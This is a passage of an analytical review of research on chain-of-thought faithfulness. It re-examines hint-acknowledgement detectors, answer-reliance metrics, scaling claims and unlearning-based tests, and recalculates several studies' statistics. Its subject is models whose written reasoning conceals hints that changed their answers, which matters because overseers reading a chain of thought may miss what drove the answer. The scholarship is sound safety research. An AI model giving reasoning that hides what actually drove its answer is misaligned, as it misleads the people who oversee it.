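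Young's figures for the pattern matcher are inconsistent. He gives its rate for each model and for each type of hint. Weighted by the number of cases, the rates by model average about 74.4 percent, which matches his overall figure, but the rates by hint average 81.9 percent, although both sets supposedly describe the same transcripts. The difference is roughly 770 cases. The pipeline's three voting models added about 840 acknowledgements that the patterns had missed if 74.4 percent is right, but only about 70 if 81.9 percent is right. The totals for the pipeline and the Claude judge are consistent, so comparisons between those two are safer.

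### Mention and dependence

Young attributes the disagreements to two different ideas of acknowledgement. One requires only that the text mention the hint, while the other requires it to show dependence on the hint by presenting it as a reason for the answer. In his example, a model writes "The professor suggested answer B" and then says that a careful analysis of the chemistry also led it to B. The pattern matcher detects the mention of the professor and counts an acknowledgement. The Claude judge treats the analysis as independent reasoning and the mention as an aside, so it counts none. Its instructions were to reject a transcript that raises the hint only to dismiss it, question it or verify it independently.

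Young considers both readings defensible. Dependence is closer to faithfulness than a mention is. The example is in the dataset only because the model switched its answer to B when the professor's opinion was added, so a text that attributes the answer to the chemistry probably gives the wrong explanation, even though it names the professor. If the answer had changed by chance, the text could be accurate and the judge's verdict unfair. But a mention might be enough for an overseer who only needs to know that an outside opinion was present and can investigate from there.

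Word matching has problems even as a test of whether the hint is mentioned. Zaman and Srivastava decided against it because a chain of thought may mention the hint only in a final check, after the reasoning is over. One of Young's patterns for the unauthorised-access hint matches statements that the model should not use the information. If a model says this and then gives the hinted answer anyway, the pattern would count the transcript as a faithful acknowledgement.

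A text can't present a hint as its reason without referring to the hint in some way. So if the disagreement arose because the pipeline detected mention and the Claude judge detected dependence, the pipeline should also have accepted nearly everything the judge did. It did so for the professor's opinion, accepting all but 2 of the judge's 1,097 acknowledgements.

The explanation fails for the metadata hint, where the judge alone accepted 297 transcripts. In Young's example, a model chose the answer "most consistent with the expected format". No pattern matched, but the judge took the phrase as an implicit reference to the metadata. That seems lenient for the detector that is supposed to be strict. Across all five types of hint, the judge alone accepted the transcript in 722 of the 2,768 disagreements, about 26 percent.

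In those 722 cases, language models with identical instructions disagreed. The pipeline only partly tests for mention, and when no pattern matches, its three judges receive the same prompt about dependence as the Claude judge. They rejected the 722 transcripts and the Claude judge accepted them, so a different definition can't explain the disagreement. However, the judges did not always read the same text. Young cut each transcript to 4,000 characters for the three judges and to 8,000 for Claude, keeping the beginning and the end in Claude's version. The median reasoning trace of OLMo-3.1-32B, a fully open model from the research institute AI2, has 3,290 tokens, perhaps 13,000 characters. This model is also the clearest case of the pipeline giving a lower rate than the Claude judge, at 71.9 percent against 81.0. The shorter excerpt may have hidden some acknowledgements from the pipeline's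 judges, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Young concludes that the detectors disagree because they measure different constructs, and that the gap is "not measurement error." The 883 professor cases support this conclusion fairly well, but the 722 do not. His paper also has no human labels to show how often each detector was wrong.

### Working out the agreement

Young reports two statistics for how far the pipeline and the Claude judge agree. The raw figure for the professor's opinion is easy to calculate. Of the 2,034 transcripts, both detectors found an acknowledgement in 1,095 and neither did in 54, so they agreed on 1,149, or 56.5 percent. But two detectors that say yes most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected if the two detectors' verdicts were unrelated, pₑ:

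κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The pipeline accepted 1,095 + 883 = 1,978 transcripts, a share of 0.972. The judge accepted 1,095 + 2 = 1,097, a share of 0.539. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both say yes in 0.972 × 0.539 = 0.524 of cases and both say no in 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.013. The expected agreement is therefore 0.537, and

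κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

By a common convention, kappa values below 0.20 indicate only slight agreement. That description is a little misleading here, because the two detectors accept such different numbers of transcripts that kappa could not have been much higher. With those totals, agreement would be highest if all 1,097 of the judge's acknowledgements were among the pipeline's 1,978. The detectors would then agree on 1,153 transcripts instead of 1,149, and kappa would be 0.064. Kappa is low because the pipeline accepted nearly every transcript and the judge accepted about half, not because they picked unrelated transcripts. Almost all of the judge's selections are also among the pipeline's.

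McNemar's test asks whether two detectors applied to the same cases have different overall rates. It ignores the cases where they agree and compares the two kinds of disagreement, b and c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (883 − 2)² / (883 + 2) ≈ 877

If the detectors had the same rates, b and c would be similar and the result would exceed 10.8 only about one time in a thousand. Even the grading hints, with 313 disagreements one way and 230 the other, give 12.7. The test assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful because the same 498 questions recur across models and hints. That hardly matters for a split of 883 to 2, but it makes the result for the grading hints less secure. A significant result shows only that the detectors have different rates, not which detector is better.

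Human labels would help with that, but agreement with them also needs correcting for chance. Zaman and Srivastava's judge, an open-weight model, agreed with their own labels 80 percent of the time. It also classed at least 80 percent of the chains of thought as not acknowledging the hint, in every combination of model, dataset and hint they tried. If the transcripts they labelled by hand had a similar mix, a detector that always answered "no acknowledgement" would have agreed with them about as often. A kappa would have been more informative than the percentage.

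### DeepSeek-R1 at 39, 75 and 95 percent

In *Lie to Me*, Young lists his test of DeepSeek-R1 as a direct replication of Chen and colleagues, who reported 39 percent faithfulness. He found 74.8 percent with the Claude judge and 94.8 percent with the pipeline. He mainly compares the 74.8 percent with their result because they also used a judge from the Claude Sonnet family, and he offers three explanations for the difference of about 36 points.

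The first is that Young's hints were more explicit. In his professor hint, a Stanford expert in the subject calls the question a common one with a well-established answer. He describes the grading system in plain English, whereas Chen and colleagues conveyed it through a snippet of Python code. His hint about unauthorised access tells the model to use the information. Models may be more likely to mention such hints. Chua and Evans's result fits this explanation, because they also used a Stanford professor, and their 59 percent for DeepSeek's model is close to the 62.1 percent that Young got from his judge for the professor hint. The two studies used different questions and judging, so the match could be a coincidence.

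Young also suggests that DeepSeek may have updated the model. The two studies certainly tested different versions, because the identifier he lists, deepseek-r1-0528, refers to a version that DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025, after Chen and colleagues' paper had appeared. That alone does not mean the update changed how often the model acknowledges hints.

His remaining explanation is that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. This seems to conflict with his other paper, which describes the same judge as the strictest of his three detectors. Both descriptions could be true, since a judge can be stricter than a pattern matcher and still more lenient than Chen and colleagues' judge. But Young never ran their criterion on his transcripts, so he has no evidence that his definition is broader.

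Young does not separate the three explanations, and his list omits other differences. Chen and colleagues used six types of hint, but the 74.8 percent covers only five, because Young left out the hint that works by reordering the answer options. If Chen and colleagues gave each type of hint equal weight, the figure to compare with theirs would be 66.6 percent. Their correction for chance switches is another difference. How much of the gap each of these factors explains cannot be determined from Young's data alone.

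Young nevertheless writes that the three numbers are "not contradictory findings; they are measurements of different constructs". Young is at least right that the findings don't contradict each other, since the model version, the hints and the detector all changed between the studies.

The second half goes further than his evidence. Only the 74.8 and the 94.8 come from the same transcripts, so he can attribute only their difference to the detectors. The 39 and the 74.8 both come from Claude judges, so a difference of construct is less likely between them than anywhere else in the comparison. If the more explicit hints or the newer version made DeepSeek-R1 acknowledge hints more often, its behaviour differed between the studies, and the construct might have been the same in both. Calling every mismatch a difference of construct would also mean that no later figure could count against an earlier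 one, which is close to the habit that worried Nosek and Errington.

Young argues in *Lie to Me* that the two studies at least agree that DeepSeek-R1 often fails to acknowledge what influenced it. The model left out the hint in about one case in four by the Claude judge's count, but in about one in twenty by the pipeline's, which is hard to call often. The qualitative conclusion therefore also depends on the detector, unless there is an independent reason to prefer the judge. The best available reason is that dependence is closer to what faithfulness means.

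Both papers are preprints by a single author, and they contain errors besides the one in the pattern matcher's figures. *Lie to Me* correctly gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate as 25 percent in one place but gives it as 39 percent in another, where it also wrongly claims that 74.8 percent falls within the range Chen and colleagues reported. But Young has released the transcripts and his detectors' labels for every case, so other researchers can correct the counts, add human labels to a sample, or score the same texts with a criterion closer to Chen and colleagues'.

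## Relying on the written reasoning: a trend that replicated until the metric was corrected

A hint test checks whether a chain of thought mentions a known influence on the answer. Researchers can also test reliance, which is how much a model's answer changes when they remove or alter its written reasoning. Reliance is separate from whether the reasoning mentions a hint, and Zaman and Srivastava found that many chains of thought that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness.

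In the best-known result about reliance on written reasoning, researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that reliance rose as models grew to 13 billion parameters (a model's numerical weights) and fell again in larger ones. Another team found a similar pattern in other models, but half of the pattern disappeared when they corrected the metric for a bias in how models answer multiple-choice questions.

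### Four ways to disturb a chain of thought

Anthropic published *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* in July 2023. In it, Lanham, Chen and colleagues describe four tests:

- In early answering, the researcher cuts the chain of thought off after a certain sentence and asks for the final answer at once.
- To add a mistake, a second model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the original model continues from there and answers.
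- To paraphrase, a model that cannot see the question rewords the start of the chain, and the original model continues. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information.
- With filler tokens, the researcher replaces the whole chain with rows of dots. A gain in accuracy over no reasoning at all would suggest that the model benefits from the extra computing time and not from the content.

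The dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the chains left it about the same, so most of the paper's findings about reliance come from the tests of early answering and added mistakes. Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The score for each set was roughly the average share of answers that differed from the one the model gave after the full, unaltered chain.

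The early-answering score was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 for ARC Easy, a set of easy school science questions, so cutting the reasoning short almost never changed an answer on ARC Easy. With added mistakes, the scores were 0.52 and 0.07, and the two tests ranked the eight sets in nearly the same order. The model's reliance on its reasoning did not match how much the reasoning improved its accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the model relied on it more than on any set except AQuA.

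### The same-answer rate and the peak at 13 billion

Running the full tests on many models would have taken a lot of computing. To compare sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a cheaper substitute, which asks each question once with a chain of thought and once without and counts how often the answers match. For n questions, the same-answer rate is

U = (1/n) Σ 1[answer without reasoning = answer with reasoning]

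where 1[…] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A high U means low reliance. The measure is the same as early answering with none of the chain left.

They justify the substitute by saying that it predicts the results of the fuller tests well, and give its ranking of the eight sets of questions as an example. That ranking is evidence about different tasks given to one large model, but they then used the substitute to compare models of different sizes. A small model's answers might match for reasons that don't apply to a large one.

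The models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion model had the lowest same-answer rate on six of the eight sets, and it changed its answer more often than the 175-billion model on seven. Lanham and colleagues concluded that models seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task only at a certain level of capability, and not above it. They suspected that the smaller models could not yet make use of a chain of thought, since they gained little or no accuracy from one.

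They also tried addition problems, where the model writes out a number instead of choosing a letter. There the same-answer rate rose with model size, and at any given size it was higher on easier problems. These models are now old, and none had the training in long reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 received, so the figure of 13 billion is mostly of historical interest. The dispute over how to interpret it remains relevant because researchers still use tests of this kind.

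### Three other model families

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) tested whether the pattern holds for language models in general. They could not use Anthropic's models, because the company offered outsiders only one size of Claude at the time and they could not tell whether it was one of those in the 2023 paper. The original procedure also requires the researcher to interrupt the model as it writes and append a special prompt, which the public interface did not allow. They therefore assumed the original findings were valid and tested other models, under the same conditions where they could.

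The replication used the same eight benchmarks and the same prompting method with three families of open models: Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion), and FLAN-T5 (77 million to 11.3 billion) together with the related FLAN-UL2 (20 billion).

With the original metric, the reported same-answer rate for Pythia DPO fell and then rose with model size, forming a V that turned at about 1 billion parameters, far below 13 billion. In Llama 2, the rate rose with size from the smallest model on, so any turning point would have to be below 7 billion. Only FLAN-T5 had no clear trend. Its results need some caution anyway, because the 77-million and 11.3-billion models have identical figures on ARC-Challenge, to two decimal places over 1,172 questions, which suggests an error in the data.

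On addition problems, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had the lowest same-answer rate for both two-digit and three-digit numbers. If the turning point depended on difficulty, it should have come at a smaller model size for the easier two-digit problems. Bentham and colleagues acknowledge that three model sizes may be too few to reveal such a difference.

At this stage the replication looked fairly successful. Reliance peaked at a different model size than before, but two new model families seemed to support the claim that models beyond a certain capability rely less on their written reasoning.

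### Correcting for a favourite letter

Small models often favour one letter when answering multiple-choice questions. A model that favours B will pick it with or without a chain of thought, even if it hasn't understood the question. The same-answer rate then makes the model's reasoning look useless, although its answers don't show that it can use the question either.

In the standard version of TruthfulQA, the correct option is always A. The smallest Pythia DPO model, with 70 million parameters, got every question in the sample right without reasoning. After Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, its accuracy fell to 26 percent.

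To correct for this, they ask each question twice without a chain of thought, with the options in a different order the second time. They call the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter N, and divide by it:

normalised score = U / N

Suppose two models both have a same-answer rate of 0.8 on questions with four options. The first chooses by content, so after a shuffle it keeps the same letter only when its chosen option happens to stay in place, about a quarter of the time. N is therefore about 0.25, and its normalised score is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2. The second model picks letters by habit. Shuffling the options changes its letter about as often as adding a chain of thought does, so N is about 0.8 and its score is about 1. (If it kept its letter after every shuffle, N would be 1 and its score would be 0.8.) The two models score the same on the original metric but differently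 after the correction, and the second no longer looks unfaithful.

The left side of the V flattened after this correction, because the high rates of the smallest Pythia models came almost entirely from letter habits. The upward trend in Llama 2 remained. The corrected metric also correlated much more strongly with accuracy. R², the share of the variation in one that a straight-line fit to the other explains, rose from 0.025 to 0.740. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the metric oversimplifies faithfulness and caution against using it.

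The first of those R² values does not show that the original metric was independent of accuracy. Same-answer rates were high both for small models, because of their habits, and for accurate models, because they kept finding the right answer. A straight line fits this V-shaped pattern badly, so the relationship among accurate models hardly affected R² until the correction removed the effect of the small models' habits.

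### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Bentham and colleagues do not discuss whether dividing by N creates part of the correlation with accuracy, but a calculation that is not in their paper suggests that it does. If a model ignores the content of every question, either by guessing or by favouring a letter, and does so in the same way with and without reasoning, then U equals N and its normalised score is 1. If a model answers every four-option question correctly with and without reasoning, its answers always match, so U is 1. The correct option keeps its letter in only a quarter of the shuffles, so N is 0.25 and the score is 4. Both scores can be calculated without reading or deleting a chain of thought.

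The denominator's own contribution becomes visible if U stays at 0.8 throughout. Suppose that a model follows the content on some questions and always picks its favourite letter on the rest:

| Share of questions on which the model follows the content | N | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 |
| Half | 0.625 | 1.28 |
| All | 0.25 | 3.2 |

The score quadruples even though reasoning changes the answer equally often in each row. The correct option changes position, so a model has to follow the content to be accurate. More accurate models therefore tend to have a smaller denominator and a higher score.

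This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation also appears without the denominator. In an appendix, Bentham and colleagues shuffle the options differently for the two runs and count how often the model picks the same option, whatever its letter. R² is even higher with this variant, at 0.862. They prefer the normalised version because the variant changes both the order of the options and the presence of reasoning.

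Their full results make it possible to compare the three ways of ordering the options. The figures below are simple averages over the eight benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Same-answer rate, original order | Same-answer rate, shuffled once | Same-answer rate, different order in each run | Accuracy with reasoning, different order in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 98 | 99 | 23 | 27 |
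| Pythia DPO 160M | 82 | 99 | 23 | 24 |
| Pythia DPO 410M | 88 | 85 | 25 | 25 |
| Pythia DPO 1B | 24 | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| Pythia DPO 1.4B | 29 | 32 | 26 | 24 |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 30 | 29 | 25 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59 | 58 | 48 | 47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60 | 60 | 53 | 53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65 | 65 | 62 | 62 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so when the orders differ, the same-answer rate is nearly a second measure of accuracy. The two rates match less closely on individual benchmarks. On LogiQA, for example, the largest Llama 2 model picked the same option 53 percent of the time but was right only 39 percent of the time.

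The table also casts doubt on the V-shaped trend the paper reports for Pythia DPO. Beyond 1 billion parameters, the average rate rises from 24 to 30 percent with the options in their original order, but falls from 36 to 29 percent when the options are shuffled once. The paper refers readers to the shuffled results for the details of its main figure. Individual benchmarks vary, but the rise on the right side of the V is weak at best.

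There is also little reason to think that the 1-billion model, at the bottom of the V, was using its reasoning. Its accuracy was no better than chance, and two random picks from four options match 25 percent of the time. On the original TruthfulQA, where accuracy is the share of questions answered with A, the model chose A for 10 percent of questions without reasoning and 61 percent with it. The chain of thought, or the longer prompt, had apparently changed which letter the model chose most often. The same-answer rate counts such a change as reliance on the reasoning. The normalisation doesn't fix this, because it measures letter preferences only in the runs without reasoning.

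The evidence for the first half of the 2023 claim, that small models produce less faithful reasoning than medium-sized ones, is poor, at least in the model families that outsiders can test. Bentham and colleagues accept that Anthropic's small models may not have favoured particular answer letters, which nobody outside the company could check. The second half, the measured decline in larger models, has better support. The decline appears in Llama 2 under every version of the metric and in Anthropic's addition problems, which have no answer letters to favour. But the larger models are also more accurate, so the decline may not be in faithfulness.

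### Reasoning that a model does not need

A capable model may not need a chain of thought to answer an easy question. Asked for the capital of France, it will answer Paris whether or not it first writes a paragraph about French cities. The same-answer rate counts that unchanged answer as evidence of unfaithfulness, even though the paragraph may be a fair account of what the model drew on.

When a question has a single correct option, a model's answers with and without reasoning can differ only if at least one of them is wrong. A model therefore has to make mistakes to score as reliant on its reasoning. The largest Llama 2 model answered 93 percent of the shuffled ARC Easy questions correctly without reasoning and 91 percent with it. At those accuracies, at least 84 percent of its answers had to match, however it used its reasoning. The actual rate was 91 percent.

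Lanham and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They write that reasoning produced after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, and that a model's reliance on its written reasoning does not guarantee faithfulness. They argue that reliance rules out some ways a chain of thought could mislead, and that without it they see no strong reason to believe the text. They also have no independent way to find out how the model really reasons, which they call a key limitation.

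That is a reasonable defence of the tests, but it supports a weaker conclusion than their abstract's claim that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. The results show that this kind of evidence for faithfulness becomes scarcer as models improve at a fixed set of questions. In slides about their paper, Bentham and colleagues ask whether large models are really less faithful or whether current methods can't find the evidence. The distinction gets lost easily. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an online essay, points out how often writers on unfaithful reasoning cite the 2023 paper.

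Low reliance on written reasoning can matter for safety even when the text isn't misleading, because an overseer may never see a harmful step that the model doesn't need to write down. If the model performs well above chance, the same-answer rate is some evidence about what Korbak and colleagues call the need to reason in writing. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular explanation is true. The addition results are mildly encouraging for oversight, because even the larger models relied more on their reasoning when the sums were harder.

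A capable model may have absorbed the facts in a chain of thought into its weights, and may use them even when nobody asks it to write them out. As another test, Bentham and colleagues suggest locating where the model stores each step, altering those weights, and checking whether the answer changes more than it does after random alterations. If it does, the text described something the model used, even though deleting the text made no difference.

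### Three scores that mostly agree

Changing the scoring rule does not always change the result. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rely more on their written reasoning in languages with less training text. Four open-weight models answered the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. The questions covered eight subjects, of which four, such as world religions, depend mainly on knowledge and four, such as algebra, mainly on reasoning.

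They adapted the four interventions from the 2023 paper. A mistake, for instance, now meant replacing one word with its opposite. They recorded the probability z that the model gave to its original answer and the probability z′ that it gave to the same answer after the intervention, and they used three scores:

- Δp = z − z′, the absolute drop in probability
- Δlog p = log z − log z′, the relative drop
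- Φ, which is 1 if another option is now more probable than the original answer and 0 if none is

If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, these scores are 0.39, 0.50 and 0. If it falls to 0.01, they are 0.98, 4.6 and 1. Only Φ resembles the same-answer rate, because the other two also rise when confidence falls but the answer stays the same.

On knowledge questions, models relied more on their written reasoning in languages with less available text. A one-word mistake changed the probability of 4 percent of answers in English and 35 percent in Yoruba. Reasoning questions showed no consistent trend. Resck and colleagues propose that a model falls back on its written reasoning when it cannot recall the answer. Four interventions and three scores give twelve comparisons between knowledge and reasoning questions. The difference had the predicted sign in eleven and was statistically significant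 in seven. Across individual responses, every pair of scores had a correlation of at least 0.67, and Δp and Δlog p ranked the responses almost identically.

The agreement is weaker in a few places. When the researchers added mistakes, the rank correlation between Φ and the other scores was only 0.48, because most drops in probability did not change the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions disappears under Φ. With paraphrasing, the difference is clear under Δlog p but almost zero under Δp and Φ, because reliance also rises on reasoning questions under those two scores.

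All three scores describe how the same intervention shifts the model's probabilities for the answer options, so they aren't independent measures. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend much on how one scores a change in the answer. It is weaker evidence that the result holds when the change is produced in a different way, and the study's findings are less uniform across interventions. With early answering, reliance on the written reasoning fell in languages with less text for reasoning questions, but showed no significant trend for knowledge questions.

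If paraphrasing the written reasoning changes the answer, Resck and colleagues also count this as reliance on the reasoning and so as higher faithfulness, whereas Lanham and colleagues would take it as a sign of information hidden in the wording and so of lower faithfulness. Resck and colleagues have a good reason for their interpretation, since their paraphrases altered the text heavily and changed the answer in 16 percent of cases, twice as often as the added mistakes did. They add that under the older interpretation, the same languages would be more faithful by one intervention and less faithful by another. That is a poor reason for choosing an interpretation if agreement between interventions will later count as evidence.

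Accuracy is a possible confounder here too, because it fell from 67 percent in English to 31 percent in Yoruba. Citing Bentham and colleagues, Resck and colleagues repeated the added-mistakes analysis using only correct answers. The trend on knowledge questions, measured by Δlog p, shrank by half and was no longer significant. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions, per tenfold change in the amount of text, shrank from 0.17 to 0.10 but remained significant.

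## Whether different faithfulness tests measure one property

Hint tests, tests that alter the text and tests that alter the model's weights often give different results for the same model, and researchers disagree about why. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović proposed testing faithfulness by altering the weights, and Marasović later helped build such a test.

### Three explanations for the disagreement

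One explanation for conflicting scores is that the tests measure different properties. Young says this about his acknowledgement detectors. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that tests that corrupt the written reasoning measure related but distinct properties. On this view, two conflicting scores can both be right.

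Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argued in 2024 that most of the tests do not measure faithfulness. According to Sun's summary of their argument in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the tests check only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether the same internal computation produced both the explanation and the answer. Suppose a model retrieves an answer from memory, writes a derivation to fit it, and then copies its final answer from the last line of the derivation. Changing that line changes the final answer, so the derivation counts as faithful under the test even though the model had retrieved the answer before writing the derivation.

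The argument is right about where the text came from, but the tests can show more than it implies about how the text affected the answer. The model's reasoning is part of its input when it produces the answer, so a researcher who alters that text is changing a cause of the answer. A contextual test can therefore show that the answer depended on the text, but not why the model wrote it.

Zaman and Srivastava make a narrower criticism, aimed at the hint test. A transformer computes through many components in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single line of prose, so it has to leave things out. They argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, meaning that what it does report may match the model's reasoning. They claim only that omitting the hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

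The test counts only cases where the hint changed the answer. A doctor's notes can leave out most of her reasoning, but if a drug salesman's visit changed her prescription and she leaves that out, the notes will mislead even if every sentence is true. Leaving out the deciding factor likewise makes a chain of thought less faithful, so this kind of incompleteness is a form of unfaithfulness, and to that extent the dispute is about terminology. A separate question is whether the text that omits the hint has any connection to the answer, which Zaman and Srivastava tested partly with a method that alters the model's weights.

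### Unlearning one step at a time

The method is called Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps, or FUR. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, start from Parcalabescu and Frank's objection. Deleting a sentence from the text leaves the knowledge in the weights, where the model can recover it. Inserting a mistake may make the model follow the mistake instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used. They therefore try to take the knowledge out of the weights:

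1. The model answers a multiple-choice question directly and again after a chain of thought. The researcher keeps the case only if the two answers match.
2. The researcher splits the chain of thought into sentences and treats each as a step.
3. For each step, the researcher takes a fresh copy of the model and trains it for five rounds to make the step's content words less probable. A penalty discourages other changes in its output.
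4. Each altered copy answers the question directly, without reasoning. If any copy gives a different answer, the chain of thought counts as faithful.

In the last step, the model answers directly so that written text can't influence the result. But a chain of thought can explain a direct answer only if the model reasons the same way whether or not it writes its reasoning out. Tutek and colleagues think they can claim this only when the two answers match. Even then it is an assumption, since a model can reach the same option through different reasoning.

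FUR also assumes that the training removed the intended step and little else. Tutek and colleagues check the first part with a score they call efficacy. If p is the probability of the step under the original model and p\* its probability under the altered one, with an adjustment for length,

efficacy = (p − p\*) / p

They measure the second part by specificity, the share of answers to 20 other questions that stay the same. Across four models and four sets of questions, average efficacy ranged from 18.7 to 72.1 percent and specificity from 94.8 to 99.5 percent. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points.

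Even with specificity this high, FUR can overstate faithfulness, because it counts a chain of thought as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. The chains had about five steps each. If unlearning an irrelevant step changed the answer 3 percent of the time, and the five attempts were independent, the answer would change at least once in about 14 percent of cases. At the lowest specificity reported, it would change in 23 percent. Tutek and colleagues report FUR scores between 22 and 71 percent, so side effects of this size couldn't account for most of the scores, though they could account for much of the lowest ones.

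A low FUR score can also result from weak unlearning, since FUR scores rose almost in step with efficacy, with an average correlation of 0.935. Tutek and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that the models' reasoning is generally faithful, because stronger unlearning changes more answers. Microsoft's Phi-3, tested on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, had both the lowest efficacy (18.7 percent) and the lowest FUR score (22 percent). When the researchers inserted mistakes into its written reasoning on the same cases, 50 percent of its answers changed, the highest rate of the four models on those questions. These figures don't show how much of the disagreement between the two tests is due to poor unlearning.

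Tutek and colleagues accept that their score is only a lower bound. An unchanged answer may mean that the unlearning failed, that the model could reach the answer by another valid route, or that the chain of thought was unfaithful. A lower bound is useful only if the positive results are reliable, and they may not be. Sun cites a finding by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also shift the scores substantially.

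Some evidence suggests that the unlearning affects the reasoning as well as the answer. When the answer had changed both with and without reasoning, a second language model judged that the altered model's new chain of thought supported a different option from the old one in 67 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the model and the questions. FUR also seems to measure something other than how convincing a step looks. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer correlated at only 0.15 with the drop in the answer's probability after the step was unlearned.

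### Chains of thought that fail the hint test and pass another

Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models three kinds of hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the correct options in earlier examples. The questions came from StrategyQA and two science question sets, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. The hint test flagged about 80 percent or more of the relevant chains of thought in every combination, which reproduced the main result of earlier studies. They then applied FUR and the filler-token test to the flagged chains, using three dots as the filler. They also ran the filler-token test on two larger models with two of the three question sets.

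Adding up the counts in their appendix over all hints and questions gives these totals:

| Model | Flagged by the hint test | Faithful by filler tokens, out of those scored | Faithful by FUR, out of those scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
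| Qwen-3-32B | 593 | 151 of 587 (26%) | not run |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 890 | 32 of 890 (4%) | not run |

Zaman and Srivastava say that many of the flagged chains are faithful by other metrics, more than half of them in some models. That is true of the chains each test could score. Most of Llama-3-8B's chains were empty or degenerate, so its 77 percent covers 94 of the 2,503 flagged chains, or about 4 percent. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 304 chains that passed FUR are 41 percent of all those flagged.

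The two tests also score largely different cases. FUR can score a chain only if the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. The filler-token test replaces the reasoning with dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. If dots had exactly the same effect as no reasoning, every chain that passed the filler-token test would be ineligible for FUR, so no chain could pass both. The totals fit this fairly well, since the dots left Llama-3.2-3B's answer unchanged in 443 cases and FUR could score 400 cases.

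Comparing the two columns therefore gives little evidence about whether the tests agree. One test measures whether the model needed the written text, while the other measures whether the knowledge in that text affects an answer the model gives without writing anything. A chain of thought on an easy question, such as what the capital of France is, could fail the first test and pass the second.

The paper also describes Gemma as having the opposite profile to the Llama models, with higher filler-token rates and lower FUR rates, and cites this as evidence that no single metric captures faithfulness. Gemma's FUR rates are lower, but its overall filler-token rate is the lowest of the three small models, and Llama-3.2-3B had a higher rate than Gemma in six of the nine combinations of hint and question set.

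The high FUR rates for the Llama models need an explanation too. Tutek and colleagues had already tested both models on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA without hints, and Zaman and Srivastava reused their setup and training rates, so the two papers allow a rough bridging comparison:

| Model and questions | Faithful by FUR, no hint | Faithful by FUR, hint followed but not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, OpenbookQA | 69% | 88% (61 of 69) |
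| Llama-3.2-3B, StrategyQA | 71% | 82% (113 of 138) |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenbookQA | 44% | 86% (19 of 22) |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 31% | 48% (16 of 33) |

In every case where the chain of thought concealed a hint, the hint had just changed the model's answer, so many of the new answers probably had only a narrow lead. Almost any change to the weights could then switch the model back to its original answer. This explanation is more plausible than the literal reading of the results, that a chain of thought that conceals a hint is more faithful than an ordinary one. The two studies used different questions and some of the samples are small, but the difference runs in the same direction in all four rows.

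The filler-token results don't have this problem, and they are mixed. In Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, the filler-token test agreed with the hint test 96 percent of the time. When the metadata contained the answer, removing the reasoning changed only 1 of that model's 659 answers. In the other 658 cases, the chain of thought neither mentioned the hint, by the judge's standard, nor affected the answer, which is about as clear a case of unfaithfulness as these tests can produce. With the black-squares hint, where the model has to notice a pattern, 14 of 38 answers changed.

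These results depend on the judge that flagged the chains, which was not very accurate. Its reported accuracy, precision and recall on 100 hand-labelled chains imply that it found only 5 of the 16 acknowledgements that people found, so some flagged chains had acknowledged the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the analysis using only chains without any hint-related words and found the same overall pattern.

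### Sampling until the hint appears

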